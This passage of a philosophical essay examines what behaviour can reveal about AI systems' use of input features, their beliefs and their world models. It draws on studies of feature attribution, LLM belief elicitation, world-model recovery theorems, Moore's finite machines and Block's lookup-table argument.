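If changing a feature of the input changes the output, and the difference is not due to chance, the system acts on that feature for at least some inputs. An unchanged output shows only that the change made no difference for that input. Suppose a fifth program refers a patient when either the smoker field or the postcode field is yes. If both are yes, changing either one alone to no still produces a referral, because the other is sufficient. An observer who tests only these two changes will wrongly conclude that the program acts on neither field. Changing both to no would stop the referral, showing that the program acts on at least one.

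A tester can try all four combinations of two yes/no features. Twenty features have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, which would take about twelve days to test at one per second, and 40 features would take almost 35,000 years. A prompt to a language model has far more features than that, so no one can test every combination. Testers have to assume that most features do not interact, and they may leave out the inputs on which that assumption fails.

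Something similar may have happened in the hiring experiments. With the simple prompt, Mistral Small 24B accepted 87% of candidates and Gemma-2 27B accepted 95%. With the realistic prompt, these rates fell to 40% and 80%. A model that accepts nearly everybody can rarely favour one candidate over another, because the rest of the résumé is enough for acceptance. The name might affect the decision only when the standard is higher. Karvonen and Marks do not offer this explanation, and it would not account for every difference between their prompts, but it would fit the return of the bias when they told models to be selective.

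A null result from a well-designed experiment can still be informative if the researchers report how large an effect it rules out. Young and Matthews gave models descriptions of patients in acute pain and varied only race and sex, indicated by name or an explicit label. Their second experiment tested 24 configurations of 17 models on six cases they had prepared and 50 written by clinicians. They paired responses that used the same case and the same random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the 1,386 showed a difference.

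For ratings of pain on a scale from 0 to 10, the data ruled out any difference larger than one point. The evidence about strong painkillers was much weaker, because the first experiment, with four models, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Young and Matthews therefore report that they detected no difference in this part of the result, not that none exists. They also used only one style of prompt, which required answers in a fixed format. Given the hiring experiments, these results do not establish that the same models would treat patients alike when reading a longer hospital record.

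The feature that matters may also be one that nobody thought to edit. Arcuschin and colleagues try to reduce this risk by showing a language model 30 examples of the task and asking it which features might affect a decision. Their system tested these features on seven models and three tasks, and found several influences that earlier researchers had not looked for, including Spanish fluency and the formality of an applicant's writing. This improves on a handwritten list, but the system proposes only features that seem plausible reasons for a decision. Such a list for Hans would probably have omitted a slight movement of the questioner's head.

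### Why importance scores are a poor substitute

Editing every feature takes so long that people often use a feature attribution method, which scores each feature's contribution to the output. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, calculate these scores by comparing the output with the outputs for a set of reference inputs, called the baseline. In one application to cancer trials, researchers took scores near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on patients' survival.

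Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that conclusions of this kind can be no better than guesses. Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores for an input x always add up to the difference between its output and the average output for the baseline:

sum of scores = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

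A feature attribution method is linear if, for any model that adds together a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function.

An attribution method that satisfies completeness can assign zero to a feature the program uses. Suppose a program calculates a patient's risk score by dividing the number of cigarettes they smoke per day by 20, and patients in the baseline are spread evenly between 0 and 20 cigarettes. A patient who smokes 10 has a score of 0.5, which is also the baseline average, so the attribution is zero even though one more cigarette would raise the score. A second program that ignores cigarettes and gives everyone a score of 0.5 also gets an attribution of zero.

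The general theorem assumes that the feature varies over a continuous range and that the baseline includes values outside the small range of edits the observer cares about. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that small range with straight-line pieces outside it, as ordinary neural networks are. We can then take two models that respond differently to small edits and give them the same score by adjusting how each behaves outside that range. An observer who sees only the score cannot tell them apart. In the worst case, her chance of detecting a real dependence and her chance of correctly reporting that there is none add up to no more than 1, which she could achieve by tossing a coin.

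To test these methods on networks that were not built to make them fail, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then compared the methods' scores with what happened when they edited the features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods based only on small changes near the input did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the images.

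The scores fail because of how they summarise behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that one can answer the question by making enough direct edits, provided there is a limit to how sharply the output can change. With 10 features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect at least 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, as it did with the yes/no fields.

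*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers a partial solution, which is to score groups of features together. It argues that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions if some features are correlated. For the program that refers when either field is yes, a score for the pair would at least avoid the false conclusion that neither field matters, but someone still has to decide which features to group.

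### Under what description the feature mattered

Even a perfect edit shows only that the changed feature mattered, and a system could interpret that feature in several ways. Pfungst showed that the horse Hans responded to a small upward movement of the questioner's head. Hans may have taken the movement as an instruction to stop tapping or as a sign that bread or carrot was coming, or his leg may have come to respond to it without his interpreting it at all. Because the questioner rewarded correct answers, Hans would have stopped at the same moment in each case.

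Further edits can distinguish between some descriptions of what a model responds to. If a model favours "Tamika" over "Todd", a researcher can try other names, colleges or an explicit label to see whether the edits that change its output all change the apparent race. "The patient smokes" and "the form says that the patient smokes" are harder to separate because they differ only when the form is wrong, which Program A cannot detect.

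Suppose a language model receives a form on which a patient has ticked "yes" for smoking, along with a note saying that the patient ticked the wrong box. If the model disregarded the "yes", this would be some evidence that it had taken the answer as a report about smoking, which can be mistaken. But a program with one rule for the form field and another for the note would make the same decision.

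## Inferring beliefs and world models from behaviour

A program with a separate rule for each field can imitate a single sensible decision, but a system that believed something about the patient would presumably show it in many decisions, from whether to order a test to how much to bet on the result. Interpretationism, which goes back to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, is the view that fitting such a pattern is all there is to having a belief. In a 2025 paper about what ChatGPT wants, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman say that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them.

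*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates Dennett's view with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us predict how bears might act as the climate changes, whatever happens in their brains. If this view, interpretationism, is right, behaviour can in principle settle what a system believes, because there is no further fact for an observer to miss.

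The definition includes desires as well as beliefs. Program B's referrals fit both a desire to refer smokers and a desire to refer everyone in the postcode area, and only the first would involve a belief about smoking. An observer therefore has to know what the system is trying to achieve before inferring a belief.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, deal with this by stating the aim in many of their prompts. They gave nine language models descriptions of cases, each with an unknown yes/no fact. The cases came from three domains:

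- whether a person in a US health survey has chronic kidney disease
- whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf
- whether the first of two conditions in a social science experiment produced a higher average result than the second

For each of 500 cases in each domain, they asked every model 16 questions in separate prompts. Three questions asked how likely the fact was, as a number, on a verbal scale or as a choice between ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for a decision on stated terms. Four gave a probability threshold for saying yes, four offered a bet, and four specified how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm.

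The terms match across the three groups. A bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking if the probability of disease, p, is above 20%, because 4p is then more than 1 − p. The threshold for screening is also 20% if missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. A model that puts the probability at 30% should therefore accept this bet but decline one that wins only 2 points, which requires a probability above 33.3%.

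Smolin and Wilder then suppose that each case has one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that the 16 answers are related only through z. For each yes/no question they use the formula

log-odds of answering yes = α + β × log-odds of z, with β above 0

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). They estimated α and β for each question from most cases. In the remaining cases, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

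Smolin and Wilder measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored lower, roughly in line with their general ability. In a harder test, they estimated a shared formula from two domains and two ways of stating the terms, then applied it to a third domain with the terms stated a third way. Predictions for the most capable models remained accurate, so z is probably more than a convenient summary of one set of questions.

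The weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision worded differently. Their answers still rose and fell with z, and Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief that they do not hold directly as probabilities. For the best models, the stated probability alone gives over 90% of the predictive performance of all the answers together, so an observer hardly needs the other questions.

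### Why the formula has to be simple

Thirteen yes/no decisions can form 2¹³ = 8,192 patterns, and a number with four decimal places can take about 10,000 values. If each decision could depend on z in any way, z could be a code for the pattern, and the formula would fit even a model that answered at random.

Testing whether some of a model's answers predict the others would detect a model that answered at random, but not one whose answers were regular but absurd. Suppose a model accepted bets whenever a quantity z was between 0.1 and 0.2 or above 0.7. An observer could predict its decisions from z, but z would not be a degree of belief in anything.

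The requirement that β is above 0 excludes such cases, because a higher z must then always make a yes more likely. The requirement comes from decision theory, where anyone who gains by screening sick patients and loses by screening healthy ones should become more willing to screen as the probability of disease rises. Smolin and Wilder also tried a more flexible curve and a second hidden number, and neither noticeably improved the predictions. So the answers seem to vary along one dimension, at least for decisions of this kind.

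### What the hidden number leaves open

A simple risk calculator would do very well on this test. It could add points for age and diabetes, turn the total into a probability, and compare that with the threshold implied by the prompt. An interpretationist could accept that the calculator has a very simple belief about the patient. Others would conclude that the test is too easy. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. They leave open whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state, and they warn that language models may form and use beliefs differently from people.

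Every kidney disease and Werewolf prompt that Smolin and Wilder print tells the model to reason before it answers. A capable model may therefore write down an estimate each time and compare it with the threshold. If so, z describes a calculation that the model repeats in every conversation, and nothing needs to persist between conversations.

In a further test of how much the reasoning text matters, two models wrote five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain and stated a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The belief seems to depend partly on the trained model and partly on the conversation, so an observer who questions fresh copies of a model may not learn what it believed in a particular conversation.

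Knowing z is also not enough to identify the features the model used. The kidney profiles list smoking alongside age, income, diabetes and other details, and two models may reach the same z from different entries. To test whether a model uses smoking, the observer could change that entry, repeat the 16 questions and see whether z changes. A change in z would be stronger evidence of interpretation than one changed decision, because it would show that smoking affects many answers in the way a change in estimated risk would. But the model could still give the same 16 answers whether it interprets the profile as "the patient has kidney disease" or "a doctor who read this profile would diagnose kidney disease".

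### Recovering the environment from an agent's choices

Beyond a belief about one patient, an AI agent that acts repeatedly to reach goals may have a world model, which is a model of how its environment responds to its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show in *General agents contain world models* that an observer who knows an agent's goals can sometimes reconstruct its environment from its choices alone. They compare this with two familiar problems: planning, which works out the actions from the environment and the goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which works out the goal from the environment and the actions.

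The environment has a finite number of states. An action taken in one state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, called a transition probability. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. The agent has a failure rate δ of 0.1 if, for every goal up to a certain depth, its chance of success is at least 90% of the best possible chance.

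Suppose that a robot works in a building with a door that sometimes sticks. An observer wants to find out the probability P that a push opens it. She never asks the robot for this number. She proceeds as follows:

1. She picks a number of pushes, say ten, and a count k.
2. She gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can press a green button and then push the door ten times, with at most k pushes opening it. Or it can press a red button and then push the door ten times, with more than k pushes opening it.
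3. She notes which button the robot presses. The choice commits it to one of the two ways.
4. She repeats this for every k from 0 to 10 and finds where the robot switches from red to green.

If P is 0.7, the chance that at most six pushes open the door is 35%, so for k = 6 a competent robot presses red. The chance of at most seven is 62%, so for k = 7 it presses green. The observer can infer from the switch at seven that P is about 7/10, or more exactly between 0.65 and 0.74 if the robot always chooses the likelier way. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would have to switch at the same point here, because choosing the other button would lower its chances too much.

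Richens and colleagues prove that for any agent of this kind, whatever its design or training, the observer's estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the greatest depth at which the agent is competent. Twenty-five pushes correspond to a depth of 51, because each push requires one sub-goal for getting to the door and another for the result, and pressing the button adds one more. The formula gives these limits:

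| Probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 51 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 451 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.02 |

The limit is useless at depth 2, since a guess of 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5, but it is informative at depth 51. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one reveals the probability if its goals are long enough. For rare events, however, the error can be larger than the probability, so the agent might not distinguish an event that happens once in a hundred times from one that never happens.

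Older theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, allow an observer to fit beliefs and preferences to any agent whose choices are consistent enough. Richens and colleagues object that a fitted model may have nothing to do with the environment, since one might be fitted even to an agent that acts at random. Their own theorem concerns the environment's real probabilities, because an agent that misjudged them badly would fail too often.

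Applying the theorem therefore requires knowing that the agent is competent. If the observer checks this by watching the robot push the door many times, she can count how often the door opens and doesn't need the theorem. The theorem is more useful when she has other reasons to trust the agent's competence.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure on artificial environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The procedure worked quite well even though their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. For the agents with the most experience, the average error was 0.066 with goals up to depth 10 and 0.031 with goals up to depth 200. But these agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model that is known to be there. It is less informative about agents that weren't designed to have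 one.

### Immediate goals and hidden states

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that long goals are essential, because even a perfect agent reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability if it only ever has goals for its very next step. For example, a robot whose goal is to open a door in one step only needs to know whether pushing or pulling works more often. If it pushes, the observer learns that pushing works at least as often as pulling, but both might work 99% of the time or 1% of the time.

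Smolin and Wilder's language models also made one decision at a time, but their prompts contained thresholds and betting odds, which gave the models a number to compare with their own estimates. The count k out of ten does the same in the door example. An agent with only immediate goals never has to make such a comparison. The four referral programs don't either, so this method could not recover a model of the clinic's patients from the programs' decisions.

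Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can see the state of its environment and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions, provided that the failure rate is below one half. At a failure rate of one half, a robot could choose every button by tossing a coin. It would still succeed at least half as often as the best possible robot, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices. The limit on the error is looser for agents that may act at random. For P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 51, the limit is about 0.19 instead of 0.11.

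The method works even if all states look the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the robot has no time limit, so after pressing a button it can wander at random until it pushes the door. Only the choice of button requires any knowledge. The goals are about the real door, so the robot may achieve one without noticing. If the goals were only about what the robot observes, it could be a perfect agent without knowing the underlying world.

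A system that reads patients' forms can be fully competent with just a model of forms if its success depends only on what the forms contain. Its competence is evidence that it has a model of patients only if success depends on the patients themselves.

### Two models that fit the same record

In the examples so far, the environment stayed the same. Bellot and colleagues ask what an observer can predict when it changes. Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. They assume that the system tries to maximise the share of patients who do well. They also assume that it is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the results of each treatment in the conditions it was trained in. The observer can see each patient's blood pressure, treatment and outcome.

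Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart by looking. The system may have either of two internal models:

| Type of patient | Natural blood pressure | Treatment that works in ordinary conditions (both models) | Treatment that works if blood pressure is made good (Model 1) | Treatment that works if blood pressure is made good (Model 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
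| 1 | good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | poor | 1 | neither | 0 |
| 3 | poor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | good | both | both | both |
| 5 | poor | neither | 1 | 0 |

In ordinary conditions, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Both models predict these rates and the same correlation between blood pressure and recovery, so a system with either model will prefer treatment 1.

Suppose a clinic uses the system for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. According to Model 1, treatment 1 will work for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 20%. According to Model 2, treatment 1 will work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The system will therefore recommend treatment 1 if it has Model 1 and treatment 0 if it has Model 2. The models disagree only about how patients with naturally poor blood pressure would respond if it were good, and the observer's record contains no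 patients whose blood pressure was changed in this way.

### Which decisions an observer can rule out

Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, no matter which of the compatible models the system has. They call it strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. When there are only two treatments to choose from, the two definitions are equivalent.

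To rule out treatment 0 for patients on the drug, the observer would have to show that treatment 1 looks better even in the compatible model least favourable to it. Treatment 1 works for all of the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is naturally good, and treatment 0 works for half of them. In the least favourable model, treatment 0 works for all of the remaining 60% and treatment 1 for none, so treatment 1 works for 40% of all patients and treatment 0 for 20% + 60% = 80%. Model 2 is such a model, so she cannot rule out treatment 0.

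If instead 90% of patients had good blood pressure naturally, and each treatment's success rate among them stayed the same, treatment 1 would work for at least 90% of all patients and treatment 0 for at most 45% + 10% = 55%. The observer could then be sure that the system would not choose treatment 0. Predictions about behaviour under new conditions are safer when those conditions were already common during the original observations.

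Bellot and colleagues prove that this criterion is exact for changes that fix a variable at a known value. Whenever it fails for a pair of decisions, two compatible models rank them in opposite orders. Observing a system that is grounded in several environments makes the predictions more precise. But if the system knows that something about patients' blood pressure will change but not what, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however long her record. The same is true if the system pursues another goal whose relation to the patients' recovery is unknown.

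She can learn even less about whether the system regards its own decisions as fair. Under the definition Bellot and colleagues use, a decision is fair to someone if its expected result would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Suppose that 70% of the people in one group do well after a certain decision. The system might believe that anywhere from none to all of them would have done well as members of the other group, so the gap between the two rates could be anywhere from −0.7 to +0.3. The range always includes both zero and large gaps, so she can never conclude that the system considers the decision unfair, or that it considers it nearly fair. She could still test whether the system's decision changes when she edits the group on a form, but that would not show whether it considers the decision fair in this sense.

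Beliefs about harm are somewhat more constrained. Here, treatment 1 harms a patient if they would have done better on treatment 0. Leaving blood pressure aside, the system might believe that everyone who would do well on treatment 0 would also do well on treatment 1, so that treatment 1 harms nobody. Or it might believe that the 40% who would do well on treatment 0 and the 60% who would do well on treatment 1 are different people, so that treatment 1 harms 40% of patients. It could also believe any figure between 0 and 40%.

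### Why the theorems are compatible

The recovery theorem is compatible with the medical example, although the theorem seems to show that an observer can work out a competent agent's world model and the example seems to show that she cannot. The theorem only lets her recover the probability of each result after each action, in an environment where the agent is already competent. In the medical example, she has these probabilities from the start. She knows, for instance, that after treatment 1, 40% of patients have good blood pressure and do well. These probabilities are all the same under models 1 and 2, so they do not distinguish the two models.

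They disagree about how much good blood pressure contributes to recovery, and transition probabilities do not determine how things that change in the same step affect each other. Richens and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, arguing that pursuing new goals in a familiar environment takes strictly less knowledge than adapting to a new environment. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which includes effects within a single step.

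Observing more behaviour would therefore help in the medical example. The observer could tell the system that a patient takes the blood-pressure drug and see which treatment it recommends. A single answer would distinguish Model 1 from Model 2. But she would be testing the situation she had hoped to predict, and there may be many others she has not thought of.

No choice of treatment would reveal what the system believes about harm. If it maximises the share of patients who do well, it chooses treatment 1 whether it believes that treatment 1 harms nobody or 40% of patients. An interpretationist could say that the system has no definite belief about this, unless its answers to questions determine one. The philosopher W. V. Quine similarly thought that even complete evidence of behaviour does not determine meaning. Someone who thinks that beliefs are internal states would say that the system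 may well have a definite belief that its treatment decisions cannot reveal.

### Whether the agent uses the model

Even when an observer can recover a complete model of the environment, the agent may not use one. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a world model. They do not claim that the agent plans with the model or knows its contents in any deeper sense. Similarly, a reader could work out the length of the lunar month from a printed tide table, although the table does not calculate the Moon's position.

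The observer helps construct the model by asking about one probability at a time and assembling the answers. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 pushes, k has 26 possible values, so the whole procedure takes 52,000 questions. An agent could store the right first action for each question and then move at random, which Cifuentes shows is good enough for these goals. The observer would then recover an accurate model from an agent that does no planning and never combines the information in its stored answers.

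This agent would be competent only at the goals the procedure uses, whereas Richens and colleagues state their theorem for agents that can handle every goal up to a certain depth. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 state-action pairs, and a single sub-goal can be any of the 2¹⁰⁰ sets of those pairs. No agent could store an answer for each set, so an agent that succeeded at all of them would have to compute its answers from something more compact, and a model of the environment is the obvious candidate. This is a good reason to expect a very general agent to use its model, but it is not a proof. The agent might instead rely on many separate rules of thumb that together imply roughly the right probabilities. An observer can also test only a tiny fraction of the goals.

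Changing what the agent knows would be a better test. Suppose someone oils the door, and the robot watches it open ten times in a row. If the robot plans with one estimate of how easily the door opens, all its choices that depend on the door should shift together, including choices made for goals it has never had before. If it relies on separate rules, some choices may shift while others stay the same. Widespread, consistent changes would be good behavioural evidence that the robot uses a model, although a large enough set of rules that updated together could also produce them.

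## When different internal workings produce the same behaviour

A robot that plans with one estimate of how easily a door opens could press exactly the same buttons as a robot that follows thousands of coordinated rules. When the evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses equally well, philosophers speak of underdetermination. It leads to a general argument about what behaviour can prove:

1. Two systems can give the same output for every possible input.
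2. Two systems that match in this way can still differ in what they register or interpret.
3. Therefore even a complete record of a system's behaviour does not determine what it registers or interprets.

Programs B and C show that both premises are true of registering. They make the same decision on all four forms, but only Program C has an internal state that depends on the smoker field. Such cases are common in ordinary software. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, routinely delete calculations whose results the program never uses, because the output stays the same without them.

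Programs A and D also match on every form but differ in what they register. Program D has to read the postcode to find the right row of its table, whereas Program A never reads it. It is less clear whether they differ in what they interpret. Gottlieb and colleagues cite Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's point that a system may act in line with a rule that is not built into it, and may often fail to follow a rule that is. Program D acts in line with "refer smokers" without containing that rule, while Program A on faulty hardware would contain the rule and sometimes break it.

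Two systems that give the same output for every input act on the same features, so the argument does not apply to acting on a feature. An observer who knew a program's decision on all four forms would know every feature it acts on.

The argument also does not show that rival hypotheses are equally likely. The observer might think Program B more likely than Program C because few people write a line of code that does nothing. But she would be relying on what she knows about programmers, since both programs produce the same referrals.

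### Moore's closed machines

The argument assumes a complete record of behaviour, which no observer has. In a 1956 paper, Moore studied what an observer can learn about a machine from a limited number of tests, without opening it. His machines have a finite number of internal states. The current state determines the output, and the current state and the input together determine the next state.

Even a very small machine can mislead an observer if its internal state changes. Nizami retells an example from von Foerster in which an observer enters the letter A several times and always gets 0, then enters U several times and always gets 1. She then enters S and gets 1, but when she enters S again, she gets 0. Entering S switches the machine between two internal states, and its output for S depends on which state it is in.

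Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the observer knows nothing else about it. For any machine and any finite experiment, there is another machine that gives the same results in that experiment but different results in some longer one. We can construct it by adding a counter, so that the new machine copies the old one until the experiment ends and then does something else. For example, a program might follow the postcode field for its first 10,000 patients and the smoker field after that. An observer who stopped at patient 10,000 would mistake it for Program B.

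The situation changes if she knows that the machine has at most K states and she can reset it to its starting state. Two machines within this limit that behave differently at all will give different outputs after some sequence of at most 2K − 2 inputs. The proof works by sorting states into groups:

1. Put the states of both machines together, at most 2K in total, and group them by their immediate output. If there is only one group, the machines never differ.
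2. Split a group whenever some input takes its members to different groups. States that end up apart after r rounds of splitting can be told apart with r inputs.
3. Stop when a round splits nothing, because no later round could split anything either. There were at least two groups to begin with and there can be at most 2K, so this happens after at most 2K − 2 rounds.

The observer can therefore try every sequence of 2K − 2 inputs, with a reset before each, and rule out every machine within the limit that behaves differently from hers. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture on such machines suggests sequences of K inputs, because these are long enough to visit every state. But visiting every state is not always enough. Suppose two machines each have three states, one button and a lamp:

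| Times pressed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | off | off | on | off | off |
| Machine 2 | off | off | on | off | on |

Machine 1 cycles through all three of its states. Machine 2 leaves its first state permanently and then alternates between the other two. Both machines pass through all their states within three presses, but an observer can't tell them apart until the fourth.

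The observer can do without a reset if the machine can get from any state to any other, though Moore's limit on the length of the experiment is then much larger. If the machine has neither a reset nor this property, an early input might permanently prevent it from reaching some of its states. Nizami notes that Ashby saw the same problem in experiments on animals that learn, since no simple manipulation returns them to their earlier condition. Starting a new conversation with a language model works as a reset, but an agent that keeps notes between tasks has no reset unless someone restores an old copy of it.

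Moore's machines also never act at random, and the observer knows which inputs are possible, but the tests still soon become impractical. With ten states and the clinic's four forms, there are 4¹⁸ sequences of 18 forms, or about 69 billion. Better methods often need far fewer sequences, but some machines are like combination locks and do nothing unusual until they receive one particular sequence. An observer who has not tried that sequence cannot tell such a machine from one that never does anything unusual. A language model's state includes the text so far, so the number of states has a limit, but that limit is far too high to be useful.

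### What identification leaves out

Moore's method identifies a machine only up to equivalence, which means an observer using it cannot distinguish the machine from others that behave identically. If she applied it to Programs B and C, she would get the same answer for both. In Moore's terms, Program B needs two states, one for each decision, while Program C has four, because its memory cell can hold either of two values alongside either decision. But the value in the cell never affects a decision, so she would have no reason to separate states that differ only in that value, and the simplest machine that fits her results would be Program B.

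Even tiny machines can produce the same behaviour through many different internal workings. Take a machine with a yes/no input, a yes/no output and one yes/no memory cell, whose output may depend on both the input and the cell. According to Nizami, there are 256 such machines. If the cell starts at "no", they produce only 148 different behaviours. For example, 28 of them simply repeat the input. Sixteen of these differ only in what they write to the cell, which never affects their output. In the other 12, a "yes" in the cell would change the output for at least one input, but the machine never writes "yes".

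Programs A and D raise a different difficulty, because the same description in Moore's terms fits both. Neither program carries anything over from one patient to the next, so each needs only two states, one for each decision, and the form alone determines which state comes next. Moore's tables specify what a machine does at each step, but not whether it does so by applying a rule or by looking up an entry. To discuss that difference, we need a theory that considers how a program produces its response.

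### A machine that looks up every reply

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that the method matters for intelligence. The target was the view that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says to it. Block imagined a machine that has this capacity for conversations of up to an hour:

1. Programmers list every sentence a person could type to begin a conversation, and write one sensible reply to each.
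2. For each reply, they list everything the person could type next and write one sensible reply to that, and so on until the hour is up.
3. The machine stores the results as a branching tree. When someone types a sentence, it follows the matching branch and prints the reply it finds there.

The programmers might choose replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give, so that the machine appears to have a consistent personality. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies comes from the programmers, who thought of every joke in advance.

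Block supports this with the example of a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once, playing white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in the other game. We would withdraw our praise on learning this, even though the moves were excellent. Block adds that Martians who reasoned by very different steps from ours could be fully intelligent, so the argument excludes only certain methods, such as looking up a stored reply.

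Block also extends the machine beyond conversation. If a being's senses deliver only finitely many distinct signals in a given period, as a film camera does, programmers could in principle list every possible sequence of signals and store a suitable movement for each. A robot built this way would behave intelligently in every situation without being intelligent.

Block's machine makes the second premise more plausible for interpretation. Someone who types "I smoke. Should I have a lung scan?" will get a sensible answer, and the machine certainly registers and acts on the word "smoke", because a different word would have led to a different branch. But it seems to use the sentence only to look up a reply, and only the programmer who wrote that reply understood the sentence as being about smoking.

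### Whether the table could interpret anything

*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's explanation of why the machine is unintelligent, arguing that the reason lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour and not in its inner processes. If that is right, the machine is not an example of intelligent behaviour from an unintelligent source. But Block allows the programmers to choose any reply a person might give, so it is hard to see which reply would reveal the machine during the hour.

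A program that looks up its answers in a table can imitate the timing of a person's replies. A person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. A table can return either answer immediately, but McDermott (2013) argues in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that it can also store a delay for each character. Observers could compare another kind of output as well, but the programmers can match that too.

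McDermott's main objection is that a table like Block's could exist without a team of writers composing its replies. Suppose researchers one day write a program that models a human mind. They could apply automatic transformations that replace calculation with stored answers, much as a programmer speeds up a slow function by saving its results. After enough transformations, the program would be a table like Block's. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the transformed version too.

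Program D could have come from Program A in this way, since its author filled in the table with Program A's answers. McDermott is right that a table is not automatically a trivial mechanism, because a lot of work may have gone into it. But the original program's internal states may not all survive the transformation. If the original worked out a patient's risk before deciding, a table of decisions need not contain any state that corresponds to the risk. On views where interpretation requires such a state to play a part in the current response, the transformed program no longer interprets the form as the original did, though it might on views where interpretation depends on a system's history.

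### What the size of the table rules out

Block's machine could not exist in our universe. Block quotes an estimate that English has 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and gets 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 sentences. McDermott estimates that a single turn allows about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs, even if the person typing uses only common words and a few invented ones. The observable universe contains only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, each far smaller than an atom.

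The same problem affects much shorter inputs to a language model. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible inputs of 20 tokens. A file of 8 billion weights at 16 bits each, the size of Llama-3.1-8B, contains about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits. Even at one bit per row, the file could hold rows for only about one in 10⁸³ of those inputs.

A system's memory limit is therefore evidence about how it works. Suppose an observer asks a system with a file of this size to add two numbers of up to 20 digits, for which there are 10⁴⁰ possible pairs. If she picks 300 pairs at random and every answer is correct, she can be 95% confident that the system adds at least 99% of all pairs correctly. The file cannot hold that many answers, so the system must use a method that works for many pairs.

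McDermott describes how a shorter program can avoid storing so many cases. A judge might say, "My name is Pradeep", and later ask what the name was. Block's tree needs a separate branch for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other possible name. An ordinary program can store the name in one place, called a register, and use the same instructions for all of them. The register is an internal state that varies with the name and affects a later answer. We could also say that its contents are wrong if the program miscopied the name. The need to save memory therefore gives us some reason to expect the kind of states that interpretation requires.

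Block replies that the argument from size cannot save the behavioural definition of intelligence. If intelligence is by definition the capacity to reply sensibly, a single conceivable counterexample refutes the definition, even if it would not fit into the universe. Adding a requirement that the system use limited memory makes its inner workings part of the definition. This is a good reply to anyone who defines intelligence by behaviour alone. It matters less to an observer studying how an actual system works, because she can consider the size of the system's file together with its behaviour.

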